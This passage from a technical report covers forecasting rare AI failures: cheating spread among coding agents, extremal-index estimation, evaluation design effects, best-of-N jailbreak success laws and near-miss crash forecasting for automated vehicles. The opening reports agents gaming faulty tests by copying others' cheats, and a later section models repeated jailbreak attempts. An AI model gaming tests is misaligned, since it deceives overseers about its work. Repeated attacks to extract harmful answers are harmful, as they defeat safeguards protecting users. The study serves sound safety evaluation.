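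Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

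Copying probably explains only part of that gap. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the first cheats must have had another cause. All the agents in a network faced the same faulty test, and many saw honest teammates fail it. In a separate experiment, seeing six such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

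The experiments that changed only the shared record are the better evidence that one agent's failure raises another agent's risk of failing. They do not show how often this happens in deployment, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

Suppose isolated agents fail once per million tasks in testing, but in deployment other agents copy each failure, causing R more on average, and those can be copied in turn. If R is below 1, each original failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures on average, including itself, or ten when R = 0.9. Over a million tasks, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%, but the expected number rises from one to ten.

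Clusters again average ten failures, so θ is 0.1. The earlier example had a 9.5% chance of any failure because its rate of one per million already included the copies. A developer therefore needs to know whether a measured rate comes from agents tested alone or from agents that could see one another's work. If R reaches 1, a cascade can spread through most of the agents, and tests on isolated agents are a poor guide to the total number of failures.

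### Estimating the extremal index from logs

There appears to be no published estimate of θ for chatbot or agent logs. A developer could make one from time-stamped logs of an earlier model or a beta test, using a risk score that is practical to compute for every query. Statisticians use three main methods to estimate θ.

The blocks method divides the log into blocks of equal length. It estimates θ as the number of blocks with at least one exceedance divided by the total number of exceedances.

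The runs method starts a new cluster after a set number of consecutive queries (the run length) stay below the threshold, and divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* recommend a run length equal to the time lag at which extremes become independent.

The intervals method, which Ferro and Segers published in 2003, uses the gaps between successive exceedances. Without clustering, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, whose variance equals the square of its mean. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few long ones, which raises that ratio to 2/θ − 1. For N exceedances with gaps T_i, counted in queries, the estimate is

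θ̂ = 2[Σ(T_i − 1)]² / [(N − 1) · Σ(T_i − 1)(T_i − 2)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

A log of 10,000 queries might have exceedances at positions 1,201, 1,202, 1,205, 4,810, 7,333, 7,334, 7,340 and 9,050. Blocks of 100 give four clusters, so the estimate of θ is 4/8 = 0.5. A run length of ten gives the same result, but a run length of five splits off position 7,340 and gives 5/8 = 0.63. The intervals formula gives 0.79. Eight exceedances are too few to determine θ.

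| Method | What the developer must choose | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Threshold and block length | The block to which each exceedance belongs |
| Runs | Threshold and run length | The order of all queries, or the number between exceedances |
| Intervals | Threshold | Every gap between exceedances, with no missing stretches |

Robert et al. point out that the intervals method avoids the second choice. Buriticá and colleagues compared several estimators on 1,000 simulated series of 5,000 points, with true θ values of 0.8 and about 0.28. The intervals method worked well for both values with the same setting, which kept roughly the top 3% of points. The best setting for the blocks and runs methods depended on θ, which a developer would not know in advance.

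Sessions also overlap in chatbot logs. If a user retries a query after 30 seconds on a service that handles a billion queries a day, about 350,000 other queries separate the two attempts in the combined log, so they look unrelated. Treating each session as a block avoids this problem and removes the need to choose a block length. But session blocks miss clusters that span many users, such as those from a shared template or a news event. To capture those, the developer would need blocks defined by time.

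Keeping a random sample of queries also hides clusters. If each true cluster contains ten exceedances and the developer stores 1% of queries at random, most clusters that appear in the sample contribute only one query, and the estimate of θ rises from 0.1 to about 0.96. Storing 1% of sessions instead would preserve the clusters within them. The software portal MaRDI describes a package that can combine independent subsets of a log and allow for missing values. If clustering changes over time, an estimator from the thesis *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events* can let θ vary with other recorded variables.

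The estimate usually changes with the threshold as well. Without an objective way to choose the threshold, any single value is hard to justify (*Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index*, 2011). Clusters can still occur at the levels a developer can observe even if the limiting value is 1. Many dependent processes have θ = 1, including stationary ones with normally distributed scores (*Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes*, 2015).

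For example, suppose successive scores are normal with a correlation of 0.9. After a score above the one-in-1,000 level, the next score also exceeds that level about 44% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, this still happens about 26% of the time. The clusters eventually disappear, but only at levels far beyond those most deployments reach. A developer should therefore estimate θ at several thresholds and check whether it rises with the threshold.

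### Declustering before a tail fit

Exceedances from the same cluster partly repeat one another, so fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as if they were independent produces intervals that are too narrow. The usual remedy is declustering, in which the developer identifies the clusters, keeps only the highest score in each, and fits the GPD to these peaks. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) lists five packages that extract the peaks, and Heffernan's *extremalIndex* documents functions that also fit the GPD.

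If a fraction ζ of all queries exceeds the threshold u, clusters arrive at a rate of θζ per query. The chance that at least one of n queries scores above x is then approximately

1 − exp{ −nθζ · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

To forecast the expected number of queries above x, the developer should use the rate ζ and the tail of all exceedances, because every query above x counts, even when several fall in the same cluster.

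Declustering leaves fewer points to fit. If 100 exceedances form 50 clusters and ξ is near zero, the standard error of ξ rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The 0.10 was too low because the 100 exceedances were not independent. Another option is to fit all the exceedances and calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole clusters, which preserves the dependence within each cluster.

### Evaluation sets from one generating prompt

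Queries in an evaluation set can depend on one another through a shared source, even though they have no time order. Jones and colleagues, for example, used a single prompt to generate the queries for each dangerous substance. Even 100,000 queries from one prompt cannot show how much riskier the queries from another prompt might be.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of queries per source and ρ is the correlation between two queries from the same source. Dividing the number of queries by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent queries that would estimate an average equally well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to prompts built from templates and families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size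 is 29% of the number of prompts. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 queries from different numbers of sources, again with ρ = 0.1.

| Generating prompts | Queries per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With only one generating prompt, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here, however many queries the developer samples.

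The loss in effective sample size varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which measures how often language models name particular people, used 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss in data from Arena, where people compare models' answers, because few prompts there repeat.

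*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data. If all the scores in a cluster are identical, the formula treats the cluster as one observation. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. With a single generating prompt, ρ can't be estimated because there is no variation between sources.

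The design effect describes averages, so it is only a rough guide for tail forecasts. A developer can apply it to the share of queries above a threshold, using the correlation between exceedances rather than between scores. If that correlation is 0.1, 1,000 tests from 40 prompts with no failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%, compared with 0.3% for independent tests.

A developer who tests a forecast on held-out queries should keep all queries from one source on the same side of the split, as with rewrites of one request. Adding sources usually improves precision more than adding queries from existing sources. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 queries from 100 prompts have an effective sample size of 526, while 10,000 queries from 40 prompts have an effective sample size of only 386.

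## How success grows with repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again, and an attacker can try thousands of times. If each attempt at a harmful request succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that when p = 1%, this chance is 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. In experiments on several leading models, repeated attempts often succeeded even when single attempts rarely did.

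A developer may therefore want to forecast the share of targets for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. After thousands of attempts, nearly every target with a moderate p has had a success, so the share without one depends on how many targets have p close to zero. Worst-query risk depends instead on the few queries with the highest p, so a line through the ten highest elicitation scores can't be used to estimate how many targets have p close to zero.

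### From exponential decay to a power law

For one target, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Averages over many targets fall much more slowly. Two research groups had found in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law:

−log success(N) ≈ a·N^(−b)

When success is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of targets on which no attempt has yet succeeded. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by 10^b.

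*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential decay for every target can produce a power law for the average. Attempts succeed on the easy targets first, so the remaining targets are harder on average and take more attempts.

Write f(p) for the density of p across targets, and suppose that f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) near zero. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N·f(p). For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only the density near zero therefore matters, and substituting z = Np gives

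∫ e^(−Np)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·N^(−b) ∫ z^(b−1)·e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density near zero must scale as p^(b−1). A flat density gives b = 1, while a density that rises steeply as p approaches zero gives a smaller b and slower growth.

The share of targets with p below 1/N is about (C/b)·N^(−b). For b between 0 and 1, the share with no success after N attempts is 0.89 to 1 times as large. So after 10,000 attempts, the number of targets with no success is about the same as the number with p below one in 10,000.

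The power law no longer holds if the per-attempt success probability, p, has a minimum above zero. If p is uniformly distributed across targets between 0 and 10%, about 1% of targets have no success after 1,000 attempts, compared with about one in two million if p is uniformly distributed between 1% and 10%.

### Which data follow the power law

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on existing data, with up to 10,000 attempts per target. Seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. All seven followed a power law, with b rising from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Six Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, tested on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, also followed a power law, with b between 0.26 and 0.49.

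Llama 3 8B's failure rate fell faster than any power law. This happened because every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, and no group of requests with a per-attempt success probability p near zero slowed the fall in the average.

The theorem only partly explains this pattern. It applies when N is large enough for success to approach 100%, but the fitted curve for the smallest Pythia model reaches only 26% after 10,000 attempts. The straight line on a logarithmic plot was observed in that range, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Growth beyond 10,000 attempts also depends on targets with p below one in 10,000, which is too small to measure with these data. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the attempts on harmful requests came in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success, so they were not strictly independent.

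The exponent, like the Gumbel-tail line, may depend on the list of targets as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems that vary widely in difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

### The Beta model

A forecast for a particular N needs the whole distribution of p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The average success rate then has an exact formula and a simple approximation for large N:

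success(N) = 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·[Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

Here α is the exponent b of the power law. The table shows the case α = 0.2 and β = 10, where the average p is 2%.

| Attempts per target | Targets that yield | Targets that would yield if all had the average p | Chance that the next attempt on a remaining target succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 86% | 0.18% |
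| 1,000 | 61% | over 99.99% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 75% | over 99.99% | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | over 99.99% | 0.00002% |

The last column follows from a result in Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), *More Bang for the Buck*. Among targets that have survived N attempts, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + N, so its average is α/(α + β + N).

The approximation is poor for small N. At ten attempts, it gives a success rate of 1%, while the exact formula gives 13%. Feng and colleagues correct most of this error by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2.

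The two parameters control opposite ends of the distribution. Near p = 1, the density is roughly proportional to (1 − p)^(β−1), so β is the rate c at which the tail of the elicitation score falls. In the example, about one target in 1,000 has p above 35%. Changing β would change the worst query but not the exponent for repeated attempts.

The chance of success also depends on whether the attempts go to one target or to many. In the example, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen target have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt instead goes to a new random target, the chance of at least one success is the aggregate risk, which depends only on the average p and comes to 86%. The 39% figure is relevant to an attacker with one fixed goal, and the 86% figure to a developer who wants no failures of any kind.

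### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their model on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They combined three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two AI judges into 12 cases. For each request in each case, they collected 10,000 attempts to measure the true success rate, then used only 100 of them to forecast success at 1,000 attempts.

They estimated α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of successes per request. Their preferred forecast uses only α and starts from the success rate observed after N₀ attempts:

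success(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − success(N₀)]·(N₀/N)^α

The baseline for comparison is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each request's observed success frequency. If a request had no success in 100 attempts, this baseline predicts that it will never succeed.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta forecast and 12.04 for the baseline. The largest Beta error was 6.05 points, when the forecast was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. With only 50 attempts per request, the average error was 2.3 points.

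These errors look small partly because success at 1,000 attempts was already above 98% in five of the 12 cases. The forecasts were less accurate when measured by the share of requests for which every attempt failed. In one case, the forecast share was 3.6% and the actual share was 1.3%. The forecasts of success were too low in nine cases and too high in two, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate risk. The test also extrapolated by a factor of only ten.

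An attack method's success rate on one attempt was a poor guide to its success rate over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another at first but overtook it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. The fitted values of α were 0.37 and 0.16, respectively.

Small errors in α matter more over longer extrapolations. For the Beta example with 159 targets and 100 attempts each, Feng and colleagues' formula gives α a standard error of about 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.27. With 39% success at 100 attempts, the forecast for a million attempts ranges from 82% to 95%, and the number of attempts needed for 90% success ranges from about 90,000 to 85 million. Both forecast ranges assume that the Beta distribution is correct.

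For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more targets often narrows this interval more than making more attempts at each target. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 targets.

### Other forecasts from few attempts

The most common alternative is to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several flaws in this method. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The line can also predict success rates above 100%.

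The early points may also follow a different power law from the later ones. Suppose the share of targets holding out after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. This share falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten. A power law fitted to those two points predicts 0.08% at 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 4%, about 50 times as much. The slowly falling term comes from a minority of hard targets that barely affects the first few points.

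Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, but they give each new attempt to the target with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using 10,000 attempts per target as the reference. Its forecasts for 10 to 1,000 attempts were closer to the measured rates than those of the straight line and of Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier fitting method, which consistently underestimated success at large N.

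Most of the improvement seems to come from the Beta fit. In a simulation with 256 attempts spread over 64 targets, the typical error in forecasting success at 1,000 attempts was 17 percentage points for the earlier method and 0.4 for the Beta fit. Directing attempts to the hardest targets reduced these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. The simulation favored the Beta fit because p was uniform between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution.

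Meir and colleagues estimate α by trying every remaining target once per round and dropping those that succeed, which avoids fitting a distribution to the counts. Under the Beta model, the number of targets remaining after n rounds, divided by the number that succeed in the next round, is (α + β + n)/α on average. This ratio grows linearly in n with slope 1/α. In the Beta example, one target in 51 succeeds in the first round, but only one in 551 of those remaining succeeds in round 101. For Llama-3.1-8B on 164 programming problems, 15 rounds gave an α of 0.34, the same value as a direct fit to data from up to 100 attempts.

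### Targets that never yield

Under a Beta distribution, every target has p above zero, so success approaches 100% as N grows. Some targets may be impossible, for example because a filter blocks every relevant answer. If a fraction π of targets has p = 0, success levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to cover this case, but the developer still has to estimate π.

A few attempts per target are not enough to do so. The table compares the Beta example with a population in which 40% of targets are impossible and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 14.8.

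| Attempts per target | Success with no impossible targets | Success with 40% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 14% |
| 100 | 39% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 60% |

In either population, a developer who makes 100 attempts at each of 159 targets should expect about 98 targets with no success. The expected number with exactly one success is 18 in the first population and 15 in the second, a difference well within chance variation. But the forecasts for a million attempts differ by 30 points.

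When p = 0.0001, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This follows from the same arithmetic as the 3/m rule, which *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies to single prompts. Resampling the observed attempts is no substitute for running enough of them. If every attempt failed, every bootstrap sample contains only failures, so the interval has zero width. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that such an interval does not establish zero risk.

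Pooling the targets helps a little. If all 98 targets without a success had p = 0.0001, another 300 attempts at each would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Seeing no successes would therefore be evidence against all 98 having that probability, but a few successes would not show how many of the other targets are impossible.

Kazdan and colleagues simulated a population in which half the targets had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. When attempts were divided evenly among the targets, the forecasts were too high because there was not enough data to tell whether the second half was impossible or just hard. Concentrating attempts on the second half brought the forecast to the correct value much faster.

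Adding impossible targets to the model does not guarantee a good fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied such a version of Feng and colleagues' model to new data. The model failed to reproduce the success rate observed at 100 attempts, so the study made no forecast beyond that point.

### Judge errors accumulate

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and its errors are independent, its chance of raising at least one false alarm rises from 1% over 100 harmless answers to 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. An impossible target therefore looks like one with p = 0.0001, and the plateau disappears from the data. In the population with 40% impossible targets, measured success at 10,000 attempts would be 84% instead of 58%.

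Missed successes distort the results less. If the judge overlooks half of them at random, 10,000 attempts give about the same measured success rate as 5,000 attempts judged perfectly. In the original Beta example, this lowers measured success from 75% to 71% and leaves the exponent unchanged.

Real judge errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge may repeatedly misread the same kind of answer. Feng and colleagues found that, for the same model and attack method, two judges' success rates at 1,000 attempts differed by 4.1 percentage points on average and by 9.6 at most. The average difference is more than twice the average forecast error, which they measured separately for each judge. A forecast may therefore accurately predict what a judge will report but still predict actual harm poorly.

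A developer can reduce the problem by having people check the flagged answers. These checks matter most for targets with only one or two apparent successes in thousands of attempts, because these targets determine the estimated density near zero.

### Attackers who learn from failures

All these formulas assume that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use earlier results to choose the next attempt. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise p between attempts, so a forecast that assumes independent attempts can be far too low.

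Suppose p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures. The attacker then has a 96% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts, compared with 39% if p stays at 0.1%. A developer could not distinguish the two cases from the first 100 attempts, because p is 0.1% for those attempts in both.

The developer can also respond to failed attempts. In the Beta example, blocking an account after 20 refusals would limit that account's chance of success on a random target to about 20%, though an attacker could open more accounts. A forecast for repeated attempts should therefore state how the attacker chooses each attempt and how many attempts the service allows. To forecast an adaptive attacker's success, a developer needs test data from complete adaptive attack sequences, with each sequence counted as one trial.

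## Estimating crash risk from near-misses in automated driving

Road-safety researchers use near-misses to forecast crashes, much as a developer would use risk scores to forecast harmful answers. Crashes are common enough to count, so researchers can compare their forecasts with crash records.

The method appeals to makers of automated vehicles because test driving alone takes so long. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, notes that human drivers may have a fatal accident less than once in 100 million kilometers. By the 3/m rule, a vehicle would need to drive 300 million kilometers without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe. The test would have to be repeated for each new version of the vehicle's software.

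### Measuring a near-miss

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 5 meters per second has a TTC of 4 seconds.

Post-encroachment time (PET) works well when road users' paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the crossing area and the next entering it. Observers can measure it from video without predicting anyone's movements.

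Braking demand, which engineers call the brake threat number (BTN), is the deceleration a car needs to just avoid the vehicle ahead, divided by the hardest deceleration it can achieve. If the gap is d, the closing speed is v and the vehicle ahead is slowing at rate a, then

BTN = [a + v²/(2d)] / a_max

If the vehicle ahead holds its speed and a_max = 9.82 m/s², the car in the example has a braking demand of 0.06. Braking alone can no longer prevent a crash when the braking demand reaches 1.

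TTC and PET fall as danger rises, so researchers multiply them by −1. A crash then occurs when the negated value reaches zero. Braking demand already rises with danger, and its crash level is 1. Writing c for the crash level and r for the number of encounters per kilometer that exceed a threshold u, the GPD gives

crashes per kilometer = r · [1 + ξ(c − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The block-maxima version gives the probability of a crash in one block, such as 15 minutes at an intersection:

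1 − exp{ −[1 + ξ(c − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ) }

If ξ is negative, the highest possible score may lie below c. The forecast is then zero crashes, however far the vehicles drive.

### From encounters to crashes per million kilometers

In *TRUST-ME*, Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) applied the threshold method to about 250,000 km of driving, in a study first published in 2017. Test drivers covered the distance in Europe, mainly Germany and Sweden, in cars with a forward-looking radar and camera. The researchers kept only peaks in braking demand that were at least 30 seconds apart, to avoid counting one situation twice. They also checked the 600 most extreme peaks on video.

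That left about 130,000 peaks. In one of their fits, the threshold is 0.170, 5,429 peaks exceed it, and ξ is 0.102. A scale of σ = 0.0404 reproduces their crash estimate, which takes four steps:

1. The cars had 130,000 encounters in 250,000 km, or 520,000 per million kilometers.
2. About 4.2% of the peaks exceeded the threshold, or 21,700 per million kilometers.
3. The crash level is 0.83 above the threshold, which is 20.54σ. The share of these encounters that reach it is [1 + 0.102 × 20.54]^(−1/0.102), or about one in 65,000.
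4. Dividing 21,700 by 65,000 gives a third of a crash per million kilometers, or one crash every 3 million kilometers.

The forecast depends heavily on ξ. If the researchers had fixed ξ at zero, as the Gumbel-tail method does, the maximum likelihood estimate of σ would have been the average excess, about 0.045. The forecast would then have been one crash every 4.7 billion kilometers, nearly 1,600 times the distance in the original forecast.

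Nilsson and colleagues compared the forecast with German statistics for 2014, which recorded 740 billion kilometers driven and 2.4 million accidents, almost 16% of them rear-end collisions. They assumed that a driver causes half of the rear-end collisions and estimated one per 3.85 million kilometers. The halving looks doubtful, because every rear-end collision has one striking vehicle. If the 2.4 million figure counts accidents rather than vehicles, the distance is about 1.9 million kilometers. Both figures lie within the forecast's 90% interval of 1.22 to 8.38 million kilometers.

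The researchers used three automated rules to choose thresholds and repeated the analysis with time to collision (TTC). The table includes the highest and lowest of the three TTC thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | Peaks used | Shape ξ | Forecast distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking demand | 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.10 | 3 million km |
| Braking demand | 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.13 | Less than 3 million km |
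| Braking demand | 0.337 | 176 | −0.09 | Far more than 3.85 million km |
| TTC | 2.43 seconds | 974 | −0.17 | No crash ever |
| TTC | 2.48 seconds | 1,104 | −0.19 | No crash ever |

With time to collision (TTC), the estimate was no crashes at any distance, even at the pessimistic end of the interval. The drivers, roads and sensors were the same, so the choice of measure alone changed the estimate from one crash every 3 million kilometers to none.

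Nilsson and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid it is v/(2 × TTC), where v is the closing speed. At a TTC of 2 seconds, a car closing at 5 m/s needs 13% of its braking capacity, while one closing at 30 m/s needs 76%. The same TTC can therefore correspond to very different levels of danger. Most of the 1,000 most extreme TTC values came from cars traveling below 10 m/s, whereas almost none of the most extreme braking demands did.

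The close match for braking demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extrapolation ratio is only about 15 and the comparison is with average German drivers rather than the trained drivers in the study. The fit that matched best also described the most extreme peaks poorly.

Nilsson and colleagues calculate that the method needs 45 times less driving than counting crashes. That figure comes from the highest threshold, which gives a lower confidence limit of 3.74 million kilometers between crashes. To establish the same limit by counting, the cars would have to drive 11.2 million kilometers without a crash. At the 0.170 threshold, the lower limit is 1.22 million kilometers and the factor falls to about 15. Neither factor accounts for the possibility of choosing the wrong measure, and the choice of measure was the largest source of disagreement in the study.

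### Eight hours of video against four years of crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko had already tried a longer extrapolation at signalized intersections in Indiana, reported in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* and a 2006 journal article. They filmed each intersection for eight hours, measured PET between vehicles on crossing paths, and fitted a block-maxima model to the one to three shortest times in each 15-minute block. They forecast the number of daytime right-angle crashes in four years and compared the forecasts with the records for 1997 to 2000. If each day has 12 daytime hours, the extrapolation ratio is about 2,200.

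The first fits predicted no crashes at 12 of the 16 intersections and 842 crashes at another, where queues backing up through the intersection produced many short PETs. Songchitruksa and Tarko then dropped four intersections with few short PETs and filtered out some observations from queues. They also let the location parameter μ rise and fall with the number of short PETs in each block and, at some intersections, with traffic volume. The table shows the final results.

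| Recorded crashes in four years | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 16 in total at the six other intersections | 0 at each | Upper ends from 0 to 291 |

The intervals contained the recorded number of crashes at nine of the 12 intersections, but most were too wide to be useful. The other three intersections had one, three and seven crashes, and their intervals ended at or barely above zero. Without the forecast of 387, the average error was 3.5 crashes. Guessing five crashes at every intersection would have done about as well, although choosing that number requires crash records and the near-miss method does not.

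The test was also not entirely blind, since Songchitruksa and Tarko revised the models partly because the first forecasts were too low. Their simulations suggest that eight hours of observation was too short, and that a few weeks would give intervals comparable to those from three years of crash counts.

### Near-crashes that did not resemble the crashes

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud tested the method on crashes and near-crashes from the same set of recordings, made by the 100-car study. That study followed 100 instrumented cars for about a year and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Fourteen of the crashes and 384 of the near-crashes were with the vehicle ahead, but only 29 of those near-crashes had radar signals good enough to find the lowest time to collision (TTC).

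The fit to those 29 negated values gave μ = −1.21, s = 0.21 and ξ = −0.096. Setting c = 0 in the block-maxima formula gives a crash probability of 0.023% per event. Multiplying this by the 398 crashes and near-crashes gives about 0.09 expected crashes, compared with the 14 that occurred. Nilsson and colleagues report an underestimate by a factor of 175.

The 95% interval was 0.07 to 0.09, which is implausibly narrow for 29 observations. Setting ξ to zero with the other parameters fixed would raise the forecast to about 1.25 crashes. This is still far below 14, so random error in ξ is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

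Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in start-stop traffic, while all 29 usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. Jonasson and colleagues attribute this mismatch to selection bias. Nilsson and colleagues add that the use of time to collision (TTC) may partly explain it, since TTC also failed in their data.

TTC did work in a driving-simulator study of overtaking described by Nilsson and colleagues. Nine of almost 1,300 maneuvers ended in a head-on collision, and the forecast based on the other maneuvers was close to nine. An overtaking driver has limited time to return to the lane, so the same TTC represents a similar margin each time. A measure's record with one type of crash is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with another.

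A forecast can also be too high. Jonasson and colleagues cite a study of 117 trips along a 2.3-mile stretch of highway that used the time until a car would cross the edge of the road to forecast 12 road departures a year. Recorded crashes from road departures averaged 1.8 a year. Some of that gap may be real departures that did not end in a crash.

### Do near-misses and crashes lie on one continuum?

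All these forecasts treat a crash as an extreme value from the same distribution as near-misses. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), this assumes that the underlying process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

Evasive action can break that smoothness. In the braking-demand data, the fit at the 0.170 threshold describes moderate encounters well, predicting about 173 peaks above 0.337 when there were 176. But beyond 0.337, the estimate of ξ drops from 0.10 to −0.09, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that drivers limit the most extreme values because they do not want to get too close to a collision.

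If all drivers reacted this way, the forecast from moderate encounters would be too high. But some crashes happen because the driver did not react in time, and an attentive driver's near-misses are poor evidence of how often someone will be looking away when the car ahead stops. The 100-car study made this problem worse by defining a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive maneuver, so its near-crash data have no counterpart to crashes in which the driver never reacted.

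Jonasson and colleagues also checked whether other signs of danger became more extreme as time to collision (TTC) got shorter. They used a dependence parameter that ranges from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for independence. It was 1.00 for speed, time spent looking away from the road, and variation in braking and acceleration. Only the length of a glance away that overlapped with the dangerous event showed signs of a relationship with TTC. With at most 29 near-crashes, the check could easily have missed other relationships, but it gives little reason to think that the closest near-crashes were the most like real crashes.

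An automated vehicle can also hit something it never detected. Braking demand is calculated from the objects that the sensors find, so an undetected obstacle doesn't raise it, whether the vehicle hits the obstacle or narrowly misses it. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the measure should reveal small safety margins and late detection, but probably not a driver's heart attack or the failure of a control unit that has a backup.

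Suppose the near-misses that an automated vehicle detects lead to a forecast of 0.01 crashes per million kilometers. The vehicle also encounters ten stationary obstacles per million kilometers, fails to detect one in 100 of them, and hits half of the undetected ones. These collisions add 0.05 crashes per million kilometers, so the true rate is six times the forecast. More driving would make the forecast more precise, but the forecast would still be too low because it leaves out these collisions.

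### Ways to repair the forecast

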